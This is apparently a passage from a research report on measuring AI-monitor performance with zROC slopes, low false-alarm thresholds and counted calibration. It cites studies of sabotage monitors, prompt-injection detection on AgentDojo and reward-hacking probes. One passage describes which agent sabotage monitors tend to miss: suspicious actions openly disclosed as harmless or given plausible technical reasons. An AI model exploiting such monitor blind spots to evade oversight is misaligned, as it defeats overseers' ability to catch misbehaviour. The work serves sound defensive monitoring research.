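The separation holds best when the manipulation adds nearly the same amount to every score, as adding a constant to an answer token does by definition. It fails when the manipulation changes the cases themselves, as temperature did by changing the answers. Prompts are in between, because their effect on sensitivity is usually small on average but can be large enough to matter for a particular model and prompt. An operator who rewrites a prompt to make a judge stricter should therefore measure both rates again rather than assume the judge has only moved along its old ROC curve.

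Only Cacioli's two papers report fitted zROC slopes. Cai and colleagues' comparisons of d′ assume a slope of 1, as do the steering comparisons in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*. If the slope were 0.6, as for the wide monitor, moving the threshold by one unit of z(F) would by itself shift d′ by 0.4, more than most of the changes in d′ in the table.

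## What a slope above or below one says about a monitor

A zROC slope below 1 means that scores vary more among misbehaving transcripts than among benign ones, and a slope above 1 means the reverse, but the slope doesn't show why. One simple explanation is that the more variable class contains two kinds of transcript, as in the mixture model of memory, where people attend to some items and not to others. Which class is mixed affects how the monitor fails and how to repair it.

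### A patchy monitor and a jumpy one

Suppose a sound monitor's scores have a mean of 0 for benign transcripts and 3 for misbehaving ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. Its AUROC is 0.98. Now consider two faulty versions.

The patchy monitor misses one kind of misbehaviour. It scores 70% of misbehaving transcripts as before, but the other 30% leave no trace that it can read, so their scores are distributed like those of benign transcripts. The jumpy monitor gives every misbehaving transcript the same high scores as the sound monitor would, but 5% of benign transcripts look just as suspicious to it. With the threshold at t, the rates are

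patchy: F = Φ(−t), H = 0.7Φ(3 − t) + 0.3Φ(−t)

jumpy: F = 0.95Φ(−t) + 0.05Φ(3 − t), H = Φ(3 − t)

Pairs from groups 3 standard deviations apart are in the right order 98.3% of the time, and pairs from groups with the same distribution are in the right order 50% of the time. The patchy monitor's AUROC is therefore 0.7 × 0.983 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.84, and the jumpy monitor's is 0.95 × 0.983 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.96. The table gives their detection rates, with the zROC slope between each row and the one above it.

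| False-alarm rate | Sound: detection | Patchy: detection | Patchy: slope | Jumpy: detection | Jumpy: slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 46% | 33% | | 2% | |
| 1% | 75% | 53% | 0.69 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 5% | 91% | 65% | 0.48 | 77% | 2.3 |
| 10% | 96% | 70% | 0.36 | 92% | 1.9 |
| 20% | 98% | 75% | 0.34 | 98% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 85% | 0.43 | 99.8% | 1.1 |

The jumpy monitor has a much higher AUROC than the patchy one, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% the patchy monitor detects more than twice as many bad trajectories. Their ROC curves cross at a false-alarm rate of about 3.5%. In a million trajectories with 100 bad ones, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the patchy monitor would find 33 of the bad ones and the jumpy monitor would find 2.

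Relaxing the threshold does little for the patchy monitor once it has caught most of the misbehaviour it can detect. Raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 10% increases the detection rate by only 17 percentage points, and catching 90% of misbehaviour would mean flagging two-thirds of all benign transcripts. A low score is also weak evidence that a transcript is benign. The likelihood ratio never falls below 0.3, so no score reduces the odds of misbehaviour by more than a factor of 3.3.

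The jumpy monitor has the opposite limit. At any threshold, the percentage of benign transcripts it flags is at least one-twentieth of the percentage of misbehaving transcripts it flags. If one transcript in 10,000 is misbehaving, reviewers therefore see at least 500 false alarms for each true one. With the patchy monitor at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, they see about 31.

Both zROCs are bent, but an evaluator with only two thresholds would not notice. A straight line through the patchy monitor's points at 1% and 10% has a slope of 0.43 and implies an AUROC of 0.84, which is correct to two decimal places. The jumpy monitor's line has a slope of 2.2 and implies an AUROC of 0.96, also correct. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the patchy monitor's line predicts a detection rate of 40% when the true rate is 33%, and the jumpy monitor's line predicts 0.6% when the true rate is 2%. At the strictest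 thresholds, the jumpy monitor's line falls below chance, though its true curve never does.

More thresholds make a mixture easier to detect, but a nearly straight zROC doesn't rule one out. In Sterchi and colleagues' study of baggage screeners, the pooled points were approximately linear, with a slope well below 1. Prohibited items that vary smoothly in how hard they are to see would produce such a line, and a moderate share of unrecognisable items might produce nearly the same one.

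The slope can also reflect errors in the labels. A sound monitor would have exactly the patchy monitor's curve if 30% of the transcripts marked as misbehaviour were harmless, and the jumpy monitor's curve if 5% of the transcripts marked benign contained unnoticed misbehaviour. An evaluator who finds either pattern should read some of the transcripts before attributing the pattern to the monitor.

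### Which repair helps

The obvious way to improve a monitor is to make it better at what it already does, for example by using a clearer prompt or a stronger model. The table compares this approach with fixes for the monitor's specific fault.

| | Detection at 1% false alarms | Detection at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Patchy monitor | 53% | 70% |
| with visible misbehaviour 4 standard deviations above benign, instead of 3 | 67% | 73% |
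| with a trace in half of the transcripts that had none | 64% | 83% |
| Jumpy monitor | 20% | 92% |
| with misbehaviour and its harmless look-alikes both at 4 instead of 3 | 20% | 99% |
| with half of the look-alikes recognised as harmless | 38% | 94% |

Sharper reading of the same evidence helps the patchy monitor at a strict threshold, where the monitor still misses some visible misbehaviour. But it can't raise detection much above 70%, and to go further the operators need a new source of evidence. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, sharper reading doesn't help the jumpy monitor if it also raises the look-alikes' scores. That monitor's operators need a way to recognise odd but harmless transcripts. If they could recognise all of them, detection at that false-alarm rate would rise from 20% to 75%.

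Storf and colleagues found a performance limit that looks like the patchy monitor's. Choosing the best of 15 prompts gave strong monitors, but further rewriting by people or automatic optimisers generally brought no reliable gain. In a smaller trial, fine-tuning an open model did no better than choosing a good prompt. Tuning on transcripts from the test environments didn't get past the limit either, so a mismatch between synthetic and realistic transcripts can't be the whole explanation. They suspect a broader limit on monitors that see only an agent's actions, but they also consider that prompting or their synthetic data may be at fault.

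Storf and colleagues' reading of the monitors' explanations supports the idea of two groups. Monitors often caught agents that wrote needlessly complicated code, did something other than what they told the user, or gave themselves away in a comment about making a change "subtle". Monitors tended to miss agents that openly disclosed a suspicious action and described it as harmless, or that had a plausible technical reason for it. Storf and colleagues don't report how common each kind was, so we can't tell from this what share of the sabotage was effectively invisible.

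A second monitor helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, their best probe detected 43% of these conversations and the best language-model classifier detected 55%. When they sent the probe's least certain cases to a language model and averaged the two scores, the combination did better than the probe alone, even when the language model was weaker than the probe. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes another possible source of evidence, an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task). Probes can read this signal while the model works.

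### Mixed groups in a deployed system

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, illustrates both faults. It reports tests of probes and prompted language models that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The misbehaviour is the user's rather than the model's, but the statistical problem is the same.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as the monitor, flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts. It also flagged 14% of harmless short prompts about security, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked, and 20% of harmless longer conversations about it. If 5% of all benign prompts were short security prompts, the overall false-alarm rate would be 1.0%, and about 70% of the false alarms would come from that 5%. An agent testing its own company's defences would be a similar harmless look-alike for a misalignment monitor.

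Kramár and colleagues deliberately tolerate more false alarms on look-alikes such as harmless security questions. When they choose a threshold, they weight the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts 25 times as heavily as the rate on security questions. This is reasonable if the aim is to avoid annoying most users. But if each alarm takes a reviewer ten minutes, a false alarm on a look-alike wastes as much time as any other. An operator could give look-alikes a second, more careful reading, and the investigative agent in OpenAI's layered system might do this.

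The attacks were also a mixture of groups. One attention probe, which learns which parts of a prompt to weight most heavily, missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. After training on long prompts, a probe of the same type missed only 1.3% of the hidden attacks. The activations therefore contained evidence that the first probe missed, and an attack that seems to leave no trace may only leave none that this particular monitor has learned to read. The extra training cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts, and the miss rate for multi-turn attacks stayed near 30%. These rates all come from one threshold per monitor, so they show that some groups of attacks are harder to detect than others but don't give a slope.

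The spread of benign scores can also change while the monitor stays the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept a probe and its threshold unchanged while updating the language model underneath. The threshold was set to flag 1% of benign prompts. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in each of the 18 main comparisons.

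If benign scores are normal, a rise of that size could come from a shift of 1.3 standard deviations in their mean with no change in spread, or from a spread 2.25 times as large with no shift in the mean. In the second case, the zROC slope would also become 2.25 times as large if the spread of the harmful prompts' scores stayed the same. Shire and Kim needed both the mean and the spread of the benign scores to account for the changes. Together these two numbers gave the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 comparisons, but in only 77% of the 22 where the rate had actually changed. An operator can calculate both from benign prompts alone.

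### Gao's four settings

Gao offers one of the few chances to estimate slopes for monitors from published figures, because the study reports both rates at two thresholds. It has four settings:

- High-stakes inputs: the monitor decides whether a medical text describes a high-stakes situation. The data come from McKenzie and colleagues.
- Refusals: the monitor predicts, before a small Llama model writes anything, whether it will refuse a request.
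- AgentDojo: the monitor predicts whether an agent will obey an attacker's hidden instructions.
- ST-WebAgentBench: the monitor predicts whether an agent that works in a web browser will fail at its task.

Of the four settings, AgentDojo is the closest to misalignment, but even there the bad intention is the attacker's. In each setting, Gao compared a monitor that used visible information, a probe on activations and a joint monitor that combined them. For the refusal and agent settings, the visible-information monitor also used forecasts from a larger language model. Gao chose thresholds on separate calibration cases to limit false alarms to 5% or 10%, and applied them unchanged to the test cases. The test rates are below, with false alarms listed before detections.

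| Setting | Monitor | AUROC | Threshold for 5% | Threshold for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | Visible | 0.940 | 0.3%, 38% | 5.0%, 67% |
| | Activations | 0.945 | 1.0%, 50% | 2.0%, 65% |
| | Joint | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
| Refusals | Visible | 0.899 | 4.7%, 61% | 11.8%, 74% |
| | Activations | 0.934 | 1.8%, 72% | 8.7%, 78% |
| | Joint | 0.935 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
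| AgentDojo | Visible | 0.786 | 2.7%, 5% | 20.0%, 58% |
| | Activations, last token | 0.803 | 0%, 5% | 18.7%, 53% |
| | Joint | 0.799 | 0%, 3% | 20.0%, 58% |
| | Activations, averaged | 0.922 (single attempts) | 0%, 0% | 0%, 11% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Visible | 0.850 | none | none |
| | Activations | 0.874 | none | none |
| | Joint | 0.871 | none | none |

In the browser setting there were too few benign calibration cases to certify any threshold, so the monitors raised no alarms. Elsewhere, Gao had required a detection rate of at least 80% at both budgets, but no monitor reached 80% at either one.

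For high-stakes inputs, adding activations to the visible text raised the AUROC by less than 0.02 but raised detection at the stricter threshold from 38% to 64% (95% interval for the gain, 15 to 43 percentage points). A new source of evidence should have this effect on a patchy monitor, although Gao points out that the activations contain no information that isn't already in the model's input. The probe only makes that information easier to use. On AgentDojo, activations added nothing at either threshold.

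In an exploratory experiment on refusals, Gao trained a probe to do well at false-alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold for a 10% false-alarm budget, its detection rate rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao had already seen the test results by then, and a version aimed at 5% made detection worse, so this is only an example of how AUROC and performance at a low false-alarm rate can move in opposite directions.

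The probe that caught none of the 38 positive AgentDojo cases at the stricter threshold, despite an AUROC of 0.92, averaged activations over the whole request. It caught four at the looser threshold, but raised no false alarms among the 75 negative cases at either, so both thresholds were stricter than intended for these cases. Gao had set them at the second and fifth highest scores of 100 benign calibration cases, and a few unusual cases can raise such a threshold. Even if the calibration and test cases were alike, all 75 negative test cases would score below the fifth highest calibration score about 6% of the time. The probe might have caught more at a true false-alarm rate of 5%, but how many more is unclear from these results.

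### Slopes from pairs of operating points

Gao doesn't report zROC slopes, so the slopes here are calculated from the published rates. For the joint monitor on high-stakes inputs, z(F) rises from −2.48 to −1.99 between the two thresholds and z(H) rises from 0.36 to 0.65, so the slope is 0.28/0.49, or about 0.6. The thresholds missed their budgets, but this doesn't matter because the calculation uses the rates that actually occurred. Three of the AgentDojo monitors had no false alarms at the stricter threshold, which makes z(F) infinite, so their slopes can't be calculated.

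The false-alarm counts in the next table are exact for AgentDojo and inferred from the rates for the other two settings. McKenzie and colleagues' medical test set has 604 cases, half of them high-stakes, and the rates for high-stakes inputs match whole numbers out of 302. The refusal rates match whole numbers out of 493. The intervals are rough and treat all cases as independent.

| Setting | Monitor | False alarms at the two thresholds | Slope | Rough 95% interval | AUROC implied by the line | Published AUROC |
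|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | Visible | 1 and 15 of 302 | 0.69 | 0.4 to 1.3 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| | Activations | 3 and 6 of 302 | 1.37 | 0.4 to 4.3 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| | Joint | 2 and 7 of 302 | 0.59 | 0.2 to 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Refusals | Visible | 23 and 58 of 493 | 0.73 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| | Activations | 9 and 43 of 493 | 0.25 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| | Joint | 12 and 45 of 493 | 0.31 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
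| AgentDojo | Visible | 2 and 15 of 75 | 1.67 | 0.9 to 3.2 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The slopes for high-stakes inputs are too uncertain to interpret. All three intervals include 1, and the three monitors' estimates on the same cases fall on both sides of it. Seven benign texts exceeded the joint monitor's looser threshold, and two of those also exceeded the stricter one. If four had exceeded the stricter one instead of two, the slope would have been 1.25 instead of 0.59. The medical set also lacks the hardest cases to score, because McKenzie and colleagues removed texts whose stakes were ambiguous. Including them could change the slope.

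The evidence is better for refusals, where the joint monitor's slope is clearly below 1 between false-alarm rates of 2.4% and 9.1%. About a fifth of the test requests also appear in the original training data, but the rates Gao got without them give a similar slope of 0.36.

The line through the joint monitor's two points can't describe the whole curve, since it implies an AUROC of only 0.87, compared with the published 0.93. Even a slope at the top of the interval would raise that to only about 0.90. If the published figures are right, the zROC must be steeper somewhere outside the range these points cover. A mixture of easy and hard refusals would explain that. Suppose that 65% of refused requests score far above all the answered ones, and the other 35% score on average 1.1 standard deviations above them. The monitor would then detect 72% and 79% of refusals at the two points' false-alarm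 rates and have an AUROC of 0.92, close to the published 72%, 78% and 0.93. This match is weak evidence for a mixture, because it fits three figures using two adjustable numbers and an assumption about the easy cases. It is still worth checking whether the refusals that the monitor misses have anything in common.

On AgentDojo, the slope is probably above 1, as it was for the jumpy monitor. Gao also recalculated the results using only the first three or first five of the ten attempts at each case, and those rates give slopes of 2.3 and 1.8. These slopes do not independently confirm the result, because the three analyses share attempts. The implied AUROC of 0.80 is close to the published 0.79, but this does not show that the scores are normally distributed, since a line through two of the jumpy monitor's points also gave the right AUROC.

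At the stricter threshold, both false alarms and both detections came from tasks set in Slack, a workplace chat program. The false-alarm rate there was 14%, or two of 14 benign cases, compared with none in the other task groups. The monitor may have rated everything in Slack as suspicious, whether or not the agent obeyed the attacker. If so, its operators should compare Slack tasks with one another, for instance by setting a separate threshold for them. Two false alarms in 14 benign cases are too little data to justify a separate threshold yet, or to set one.

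None of these slopes should be applied to a sabotage monitor. They were estimated on refusals, medical texts and hijacked agents, and in two of those three settings the estimates are based on only a handful of false alarms. Gao kept the score of every test case, so someone with those scores could get better estimates for the same monitors without new experiments, by fitting the unequal-variance model and a mixture model to all the thresholds instead of two.

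## Very low false-alarm rates: fitted curves or counted alarms

A company that runs a million trajectories might be able to handle a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, which means about 100 false alarms. But at a threshold with that rate, a test set of 1,000 benign transcripts has a 90% chance of producing no false alarms. An evaluator can either fit a curve at higher rates, where there are enough false alarms to count, and extend it to 0.01%, or collect enough benign transcripts to support a claim about 0.01% directly.

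### Extending a fitted curve

Fitting a curve uses data efficiently. As *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests* (2020) explains, if some order-preserving transformation of the scores makes both classes normal, estimating the ROC curve requires estimating only two numbers, such as the intercept and slope of the zROC line. Scores far from the threshold of interest help to estimate these numbers, whereas the empirical curve, drawn directly from the counts, can be very jagged in a small sample.

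Suppose a monitor detects 80% of misbehaviour at a false-alarm rate of 10% and 50% at a rate of 1%. The zROC slope between these points is 0.806. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, z(F) is −3.719, and the line gives

z(H) = 0 + 0.806 × (−3.719 + 2.326) = −1.12

This is a detection rate of 13%. But there are other ways to draw a straight line through the same two points. The logit of a rate p is ln[p/(1 − p)], the logarithm of its odds. In logit units the slope is 0.578, and the line gives

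logit(H) = 0 + 0.578 × (−9.210 + 4.595) = −2.67

The predicted detection rate is now 6.5%, half the previous figure. In *Logit ROCs* (2026), Staley, Bhatt and Stastny proposed a model of monitors that is linear in logit units.

If the scores of each class follow a logistic distribution, the result is a straight line in logit units. The logistic distribution looks much like a normal distribution but has heavier tails, so the threshold must rise further to exclude the last few benign transcripts, and the monitor misses more of the misbehaviour. For this monitor, each tenfold cut in the false-alarm rate divides the odds of detection by about 3.8 under the logistic model, whereas the cut from 1% to 0.1% divides them by only 2.7 under the normal model.

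A third model, in the form of the dual-process model of memory, fits the same two points. In this model, 24% of misbehaviour is so blatant that it scores above everything benign, and the rest has a d′ of 1.91.

| False-alarm rate | Straight line in z units | Straight line in logit units | 24% blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88% | 86% | 89% |
| 10% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3% | 64% | 66% | 63% |
| 1% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
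| 0.1% | 27% | 21% | 33% |
| 0.01% | 13% | 6.5% | 27% |

At false-alarm rates between 1% and 20%, the models' predicted detection rates differ by at most three percentage points, but at 0.01% the highest prediction is four times the lowest. The two measured points alone show only that the detection rate at 0.01% is between 0 and 50%, because raising a threshold can't increase detection. It could realistically be zero. If one benign transcript in 5,000 scored above every transcript containing misbehaviour, the monitor would detect nothing at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, but its detection rate at 1% would hardly change.

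Even a large benign sample may not show which fitted line is right. Suppose the evaluator tests 10,000 benign transcripts and sets the threshold at the tenth highest score, to estimate the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The true false-alarm rate at that threshold could be from about 0.05% to 0.17%. Over that range, the line in z units predicts a detection rate of 22% to 31%, and the line in logit units predicts 15% to 26%. A measured detection rate of 24% would be consistent with both.

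Even with the right model, the slope estimate is uncertain. With 200 positives and 200 negatives, the invented judge's slope was estimated to lie between 0.55 and 0.90. With d_a held at 1.51, a slope of 0.55 predicts 32% detection at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and a slope of 0.90 predicts 9%.

The choice of model can distort a fitted ROC curve. *An overview of methods for receiver operating characteristic analysis* (2024) fitted several models to antibody measurements from transplant patients who had received a COVID-19 vaccine. The fit that assumed normally distributed measurements was probably biased and understated the uncertainty. Another model assumed a normal shape for the ROC curve but not for the measurements, and its confidence band contained almost all of the empirical curve. This is another reason to fit a monitor's score levels instead of its raw scores, but it doesn't show that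 the fitted curve stays accurate beyond the data.

*Semiparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* (2026) used simulations with 300 cases in each group to isolate the effect of the measurement scale. One method worked on the raw scale and another on a logarithmic scale, and each did well when its scale was the right one. When the right scale lay between the two, the logarithmic method tended to underestimate detection at low false-alarm rates, and the raw-scale method underestimated it at high ones. A third method, which estimated the scale from the data, closely followed the true curve on average. But an average over 1,000 simulated datasets can hide large errors in individual ones, and an evaluator usually has only one dataset.

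### Certifying a threshold by counting

Counting false alarms on benign transcripts requires no assumption about the shape of the curve. But if the threshold is simply set to flag 1% of the benign transcripts in a calibration set, the true false-alarm rate will exceed 1% about half the time by chance. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) shows in simulations that this method doesn't reliably keep the true rate below the limit.

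A stricter rule gives a guarantee. Take m independent benign units, set the threshold at the highest of their scores, and flag only cases that score above it. The true false-alarm rate can exceed α only if none of the m scores fell in the top α of the benign distribution. The chance of that is at most (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep this chance at or below δ, the evaluator needs

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

With δ = 5%, or 95% confidence, the requirements are:

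| Limit on the false-alarm rate (α) | Independent benign units needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Setting the threshold requires roughly 3/α benign cases. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that this requirement applies only to cases held back for that purpose, so the data used to train the classifier can be of any size.

Meeting the minimum gives an unnecessarily strict threshold. With 299 benign units, the highest score has an average false-alarm rate of only 0.33%, a third of what the operator can tolerate. A larger calibration set allows a lower threshold. If k is the threshold's rank counted from the lowest score, the chance that the true rate exceeds α is at most

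v(k) = Σ (m choose j) (1 − α)ʲ αᵐ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to m

*Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) restates an algorithm that chooses the smallest k for which v(k) is at most δ. For a limit of 1% with 95% confidence, the algorithm gives the following thresholds. The last column shows what the monitor in the earlier example would detect at the average false-alarm rate, if its zROC is straight.

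| Benign units | Threshold | Average false-alarm rate | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | Highest score | 0.33% | 38% |
| 473 | Second highest | 0.42% | 40% |
| 1,568 | Tenth highest | 0.64% | 45% |

The guarantee covers only false alarms. Gao stresses that 59 benign units are enough to identify a threshold for a 5% limit but don't measure detection. A monitor that gave every transcript a random score would pass just as easily. Estimating the detection rate requires a separate count of how many positives the monitor flags. If it flags 50 out of 100, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 60%.

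The rule also assumes the benign calibration cases are independent and come from the same distribution as the cases the monitor will later score. In Gao's AgentDojo experiment, the rule put the activation probe's false-alarm rate below 8.9% with 95% confidence, but the probe flagged 14 of 75 benign test cases (19%). The chance of so many false alarms would have been about 0.2% if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution. More calibration cases of the same kind would not have helped.

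Trying several monitors also weakens the guarantee. Suppose an evaluator compares 15 prompts, certifies a threshold for each on the same benign cases, and deploys the prompt that detects the most. The evaluator can safely keep 95% confidence in the chosen prompt by dividing δ by 15, which raises the minimum number of benign cases for a 1% limit from 299 to 568. Setting the threshold on new benign cases after choosing the prompt would avoid this increase.

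The rule stays valid when scores tie, because the monitor flags only scores strictly above the threshold, but ties can make the monitor useless. If a judge gives even one of the 299 benign transcripts its top score of 10, the certified threshold is 10 and the monitor can never flag anything.

A company with a million trajectories has more than enough benign ones to certify a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, but they are unlabelled. If one trajectory in 10,000 is bad, a random sample of 30,000 contains about three bad ones, and a good monitor will rank them near the top. If the threshold is set at the highest score in the sample, the monitor will then miss most misbehaviour. Reviewers can avoid this by reading the sample from the highest score down until they reach the first benign trajectory, and setting the threshold at its score.

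A fitted curve can help the company decide whether to collect the data. In the earlier example, the straight lines predict detection rates of 13% and 6.5% at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. If neither would be worth the cost of running the monitor, the company could look for a better one before certifying this one. But the fits alone aren't enough to rule this monitor out, because the third model predicts 27%.

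### Many chances to raise an alarm

False alarms accumulate over steps, so long trajectories require very low per-step rates. Keeping the false-alarm rate at 1% for a trajectory of fifty independent steps requires a rate of about 0.02% per step. Certifying that per-step rate would take about 15,000 independent steps, roughly the number in 299 such trajectories. It is safer to apply the rule to the highest score from each of 299 trajectories, because this works however strongly the steps within a trajectory depend on one another.

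Taking the highest score also changes the shape of the distribution. For ten independent scores from a standard normal distribution, the highest has a mean of 1.54 and a standard deviation of 0.59, and its right tail is longer than its left. As the number of steps grows, the distribution approaches a Gumbel distribution for maxima, the mirror image of the distribution used in the Gumbel model of memory. A slope measured on single steps therefore doesn't apply to whole trajectories.

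The sound monitor from the previous section illustrates this. It gives benign steps a mean score of 0 and misbehaving steps a mean score of 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose each bad trajectory contains exactly one misbehaving step and the scores are independent. The operator flags a trajectory if its highest score exceeds the threshold.

| | 1 step | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
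| Detection at a 0.1% false-alarm rate | 46% | 24% | 13% |
| Detection at 1% | 75% | 47% | 30% |
| Detection at 10% | 96% | 78% | 60% |
| zROC slope between 1% and 10% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

The false-alarm rates in the table are for whole trajectories. With more benign steps, the threshold must be higher to keep the same false-alarm rate, so the same misbehaving step becomes harder to catch. The slope falls because the highest score varies less across benign trajectories than across bad ones, where it often comes from the single misbehaving step. If all ten steps were misbehaviour, the monitor would detect 99.8% of bad trajectories at a false-alarm rate of 1%. An evaluator who tests only on persistent misbehaviour could therefore greatly overestimate how well the monitor catches a single bad action.

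Gao saw a similar decline on AgentDojo after recalibrating the thresholds for different numbers of attempts. With a 5% budget, the monitor that read visible information detected 5 of 14 positive cases with one attempt per case and 2 of 38 with ten. These counts are small, and the positive cases changed as the number of attempts grew. Gao adds that a system that stops at its first alarm needs its own calibration, because stopping prevents later attempts.

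Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues designed their CRC Monitor for repeated checks. According to *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, it stops a language model's output as soon as the safety score of the latest step falls below a calibrated threshold. This performed nearly as well as methods that analyse the whole history of scores. The calibration allows for the possibility that a small validation set, by chance, shows fewer false alarms than new data would.

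Running two monitors on one trajectory also creates more chances for an alarm. Suppose each monitor has a false-alarm rate of 1% and detects 50% of misbehaviour, and reviewers read anything that either one flags. If the monitors' errors are independent, the pair detects 75% of misbehaviour with a false-alarm rate of about 2%. If their misses are independent but they raise false alarms on exactly the same benign trajectories, the pair still detects 75% of misbehaviour and the false-alarm rate stays at 1%. In the worst case, they catch the same misbehaviour but raise independent false alarms, so the second monitor roughly doubles the false alarms and detects nothing new.

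Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, prove a general version of this for two medical tests. When a positive result on either test counts as a positive overall, performance improves as the tests become less correlated on diseased patients and more correlated on healthy ones. Data from three sets of mammograms, read by radiologists and AI systems, agreed with the theory. Their analysis also implies that if one of two monitors combined this way runs at a fixed threshold with a false-alarm rate of 1%, the pair's rate can't fall below 1%, however strict the other becomes.

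### Reporting performance at low rates

The simplest proposal is to report detection rates at a few fixed false-alarm rates. For misalignment classifiers, the blog post *PSA* recommends using false-alarm rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and plotting the ROC curve with both axes on a logarithmic scale. The idea comes from research on privacy attacks, which try to extract sensitive information about individuals. An attack that reliably exposes one person in 1,000 and guesses about everyone else is serious, but it could have the same AUROC, 0.5005, as an attack that does very slightly better than guessing on everybody. At a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, the first would detect about 0.1% of positives and the second about 0.001%.

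Reporting the slope as well shows how the detection rate changes with the false-alarm budget. Three monitors that each detect 50% of misbehaviour at a false-alarm rate of 1% would detect 32%, 22% and 14% at 0.1% if their slopes were 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4. A reader with all three detection rates that *PSA* recommends can calculate a slope from two and check whether the third lies on the same line.

The detection rate at a 0.1% false-alarm rate will often be unreliable. With 1,000 benign test transcripts, it depends on a single false alarm. If the evaluator sets the threshold at the highest benign score, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0.003% to 0.37%. For the monitor that detects 50% at a 1% false-alarm rate, the line in z units gives detection rates from 8% to 39% over that range. A detection rate at 0.1% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many benign transcripts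 were tested.

Plotting both rates on logarithmic axes spreads out the part of the curve that an ordinary plot compresses at the left edge. If the curve levels off towards the left, some misbehaviour is blatant enough to be caught even at very strict thresholds. If it drops steeply, some benign transcripts score as high as the worst misbehaviour. When both rates are low, a straight line in logit units is also nearly straight on logarithmic axes and has the same slope.

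The zROC slope differs from the slope on logarithmic axes. The example monitor with a straight zROC has a zROC slope of 0.81 throughout, but its slope on logarithmic axes is 0.27 between false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1% and 0.31 between 0.1% and 0.01%. The logarithmic vertical axis also makes strong monitors hard to tell apart. Detection rates of 98% and 99% look almost identical on it, although the second monitor has half the miss rate. A zROC plot stretches both ends of each axis, so differences between strong monitors are visible, as are differences at low false-alarm rates.

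Partial AUROC measures the area under part of the curve, such as where the false-alarm rate is below 10%. Dividing this area by the width of the range gives the average detection rate there. Gao's refusal probe that gained detection while losing AUROC was trained to maximise this kind of area. However, false-alarm rates below 1% make up only a tenth of the range below 10% on a linear axis.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) puts the false-alarm rate on a logarithmic axis and measures the area between 0.1% and 10%, so rates below 1% make up half the range. It presents this area as a better measure than the detection rate at a single false-alarm rate, which it describes as too sensitive to noise. The wide and narrow monitors with an AUROC of 0.95 have average detection rates of 80% and 64% over false-alarm rates below 10% on an ordinary axis, but 70%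 and 38% between 0.1% and 10% on a logarithmic axis.

Averaging still hides how quickly detection falls as the threshold tightens. The even monitor, with a slope of 1.0 and an AUROC of 0.95, averages 51% detection on the logarithmic axis. So does a monitor with a slope of 0.6 and an AUROC of 0.89. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the even monitor detects 22% of misbehaviour and the other detects 33%. At 10%, the even monitor detects 85% and the other 74%. An operator who knew only the average couldn't choose between them, but one who also knew the slopes could choose based on how many false alarms the reviewers could handle.

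## Do the model's assumptions hold for classifiers and LLM judges?

The unequal-variance model comes from experiments on people, and nobody builds monitors to satisfy its assumptions. The argument for applying it to them has six premises:

1. All cases fall on one line of evidence, so a single number captures everything that the monitor uses to decide.
2. Some order-preserving rescaling of that number makes both the positives and the negatives normally distributed.
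3. The spread of each class means something, such as how much its cases differ from one another.
4. Operators can move the threshold without changing the evidence.
5. The cases are independent.
6. The positives in the test set resemble the misbehaviour that the monitor will meet in use.

If all six assumptions hold, an evaluator can use the d_a and slope from a test to predict how the monitor will perform at other thresholds after deployment.

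### 1. One line of evidence

The model assumes that evidence lies on a single dimension. Probes and judges that give a suspicion score meet this assumption trivially, because each outputs one number. It can still fail in a more important sense if a score of 70 means different things for different kinds of misbehaviour.

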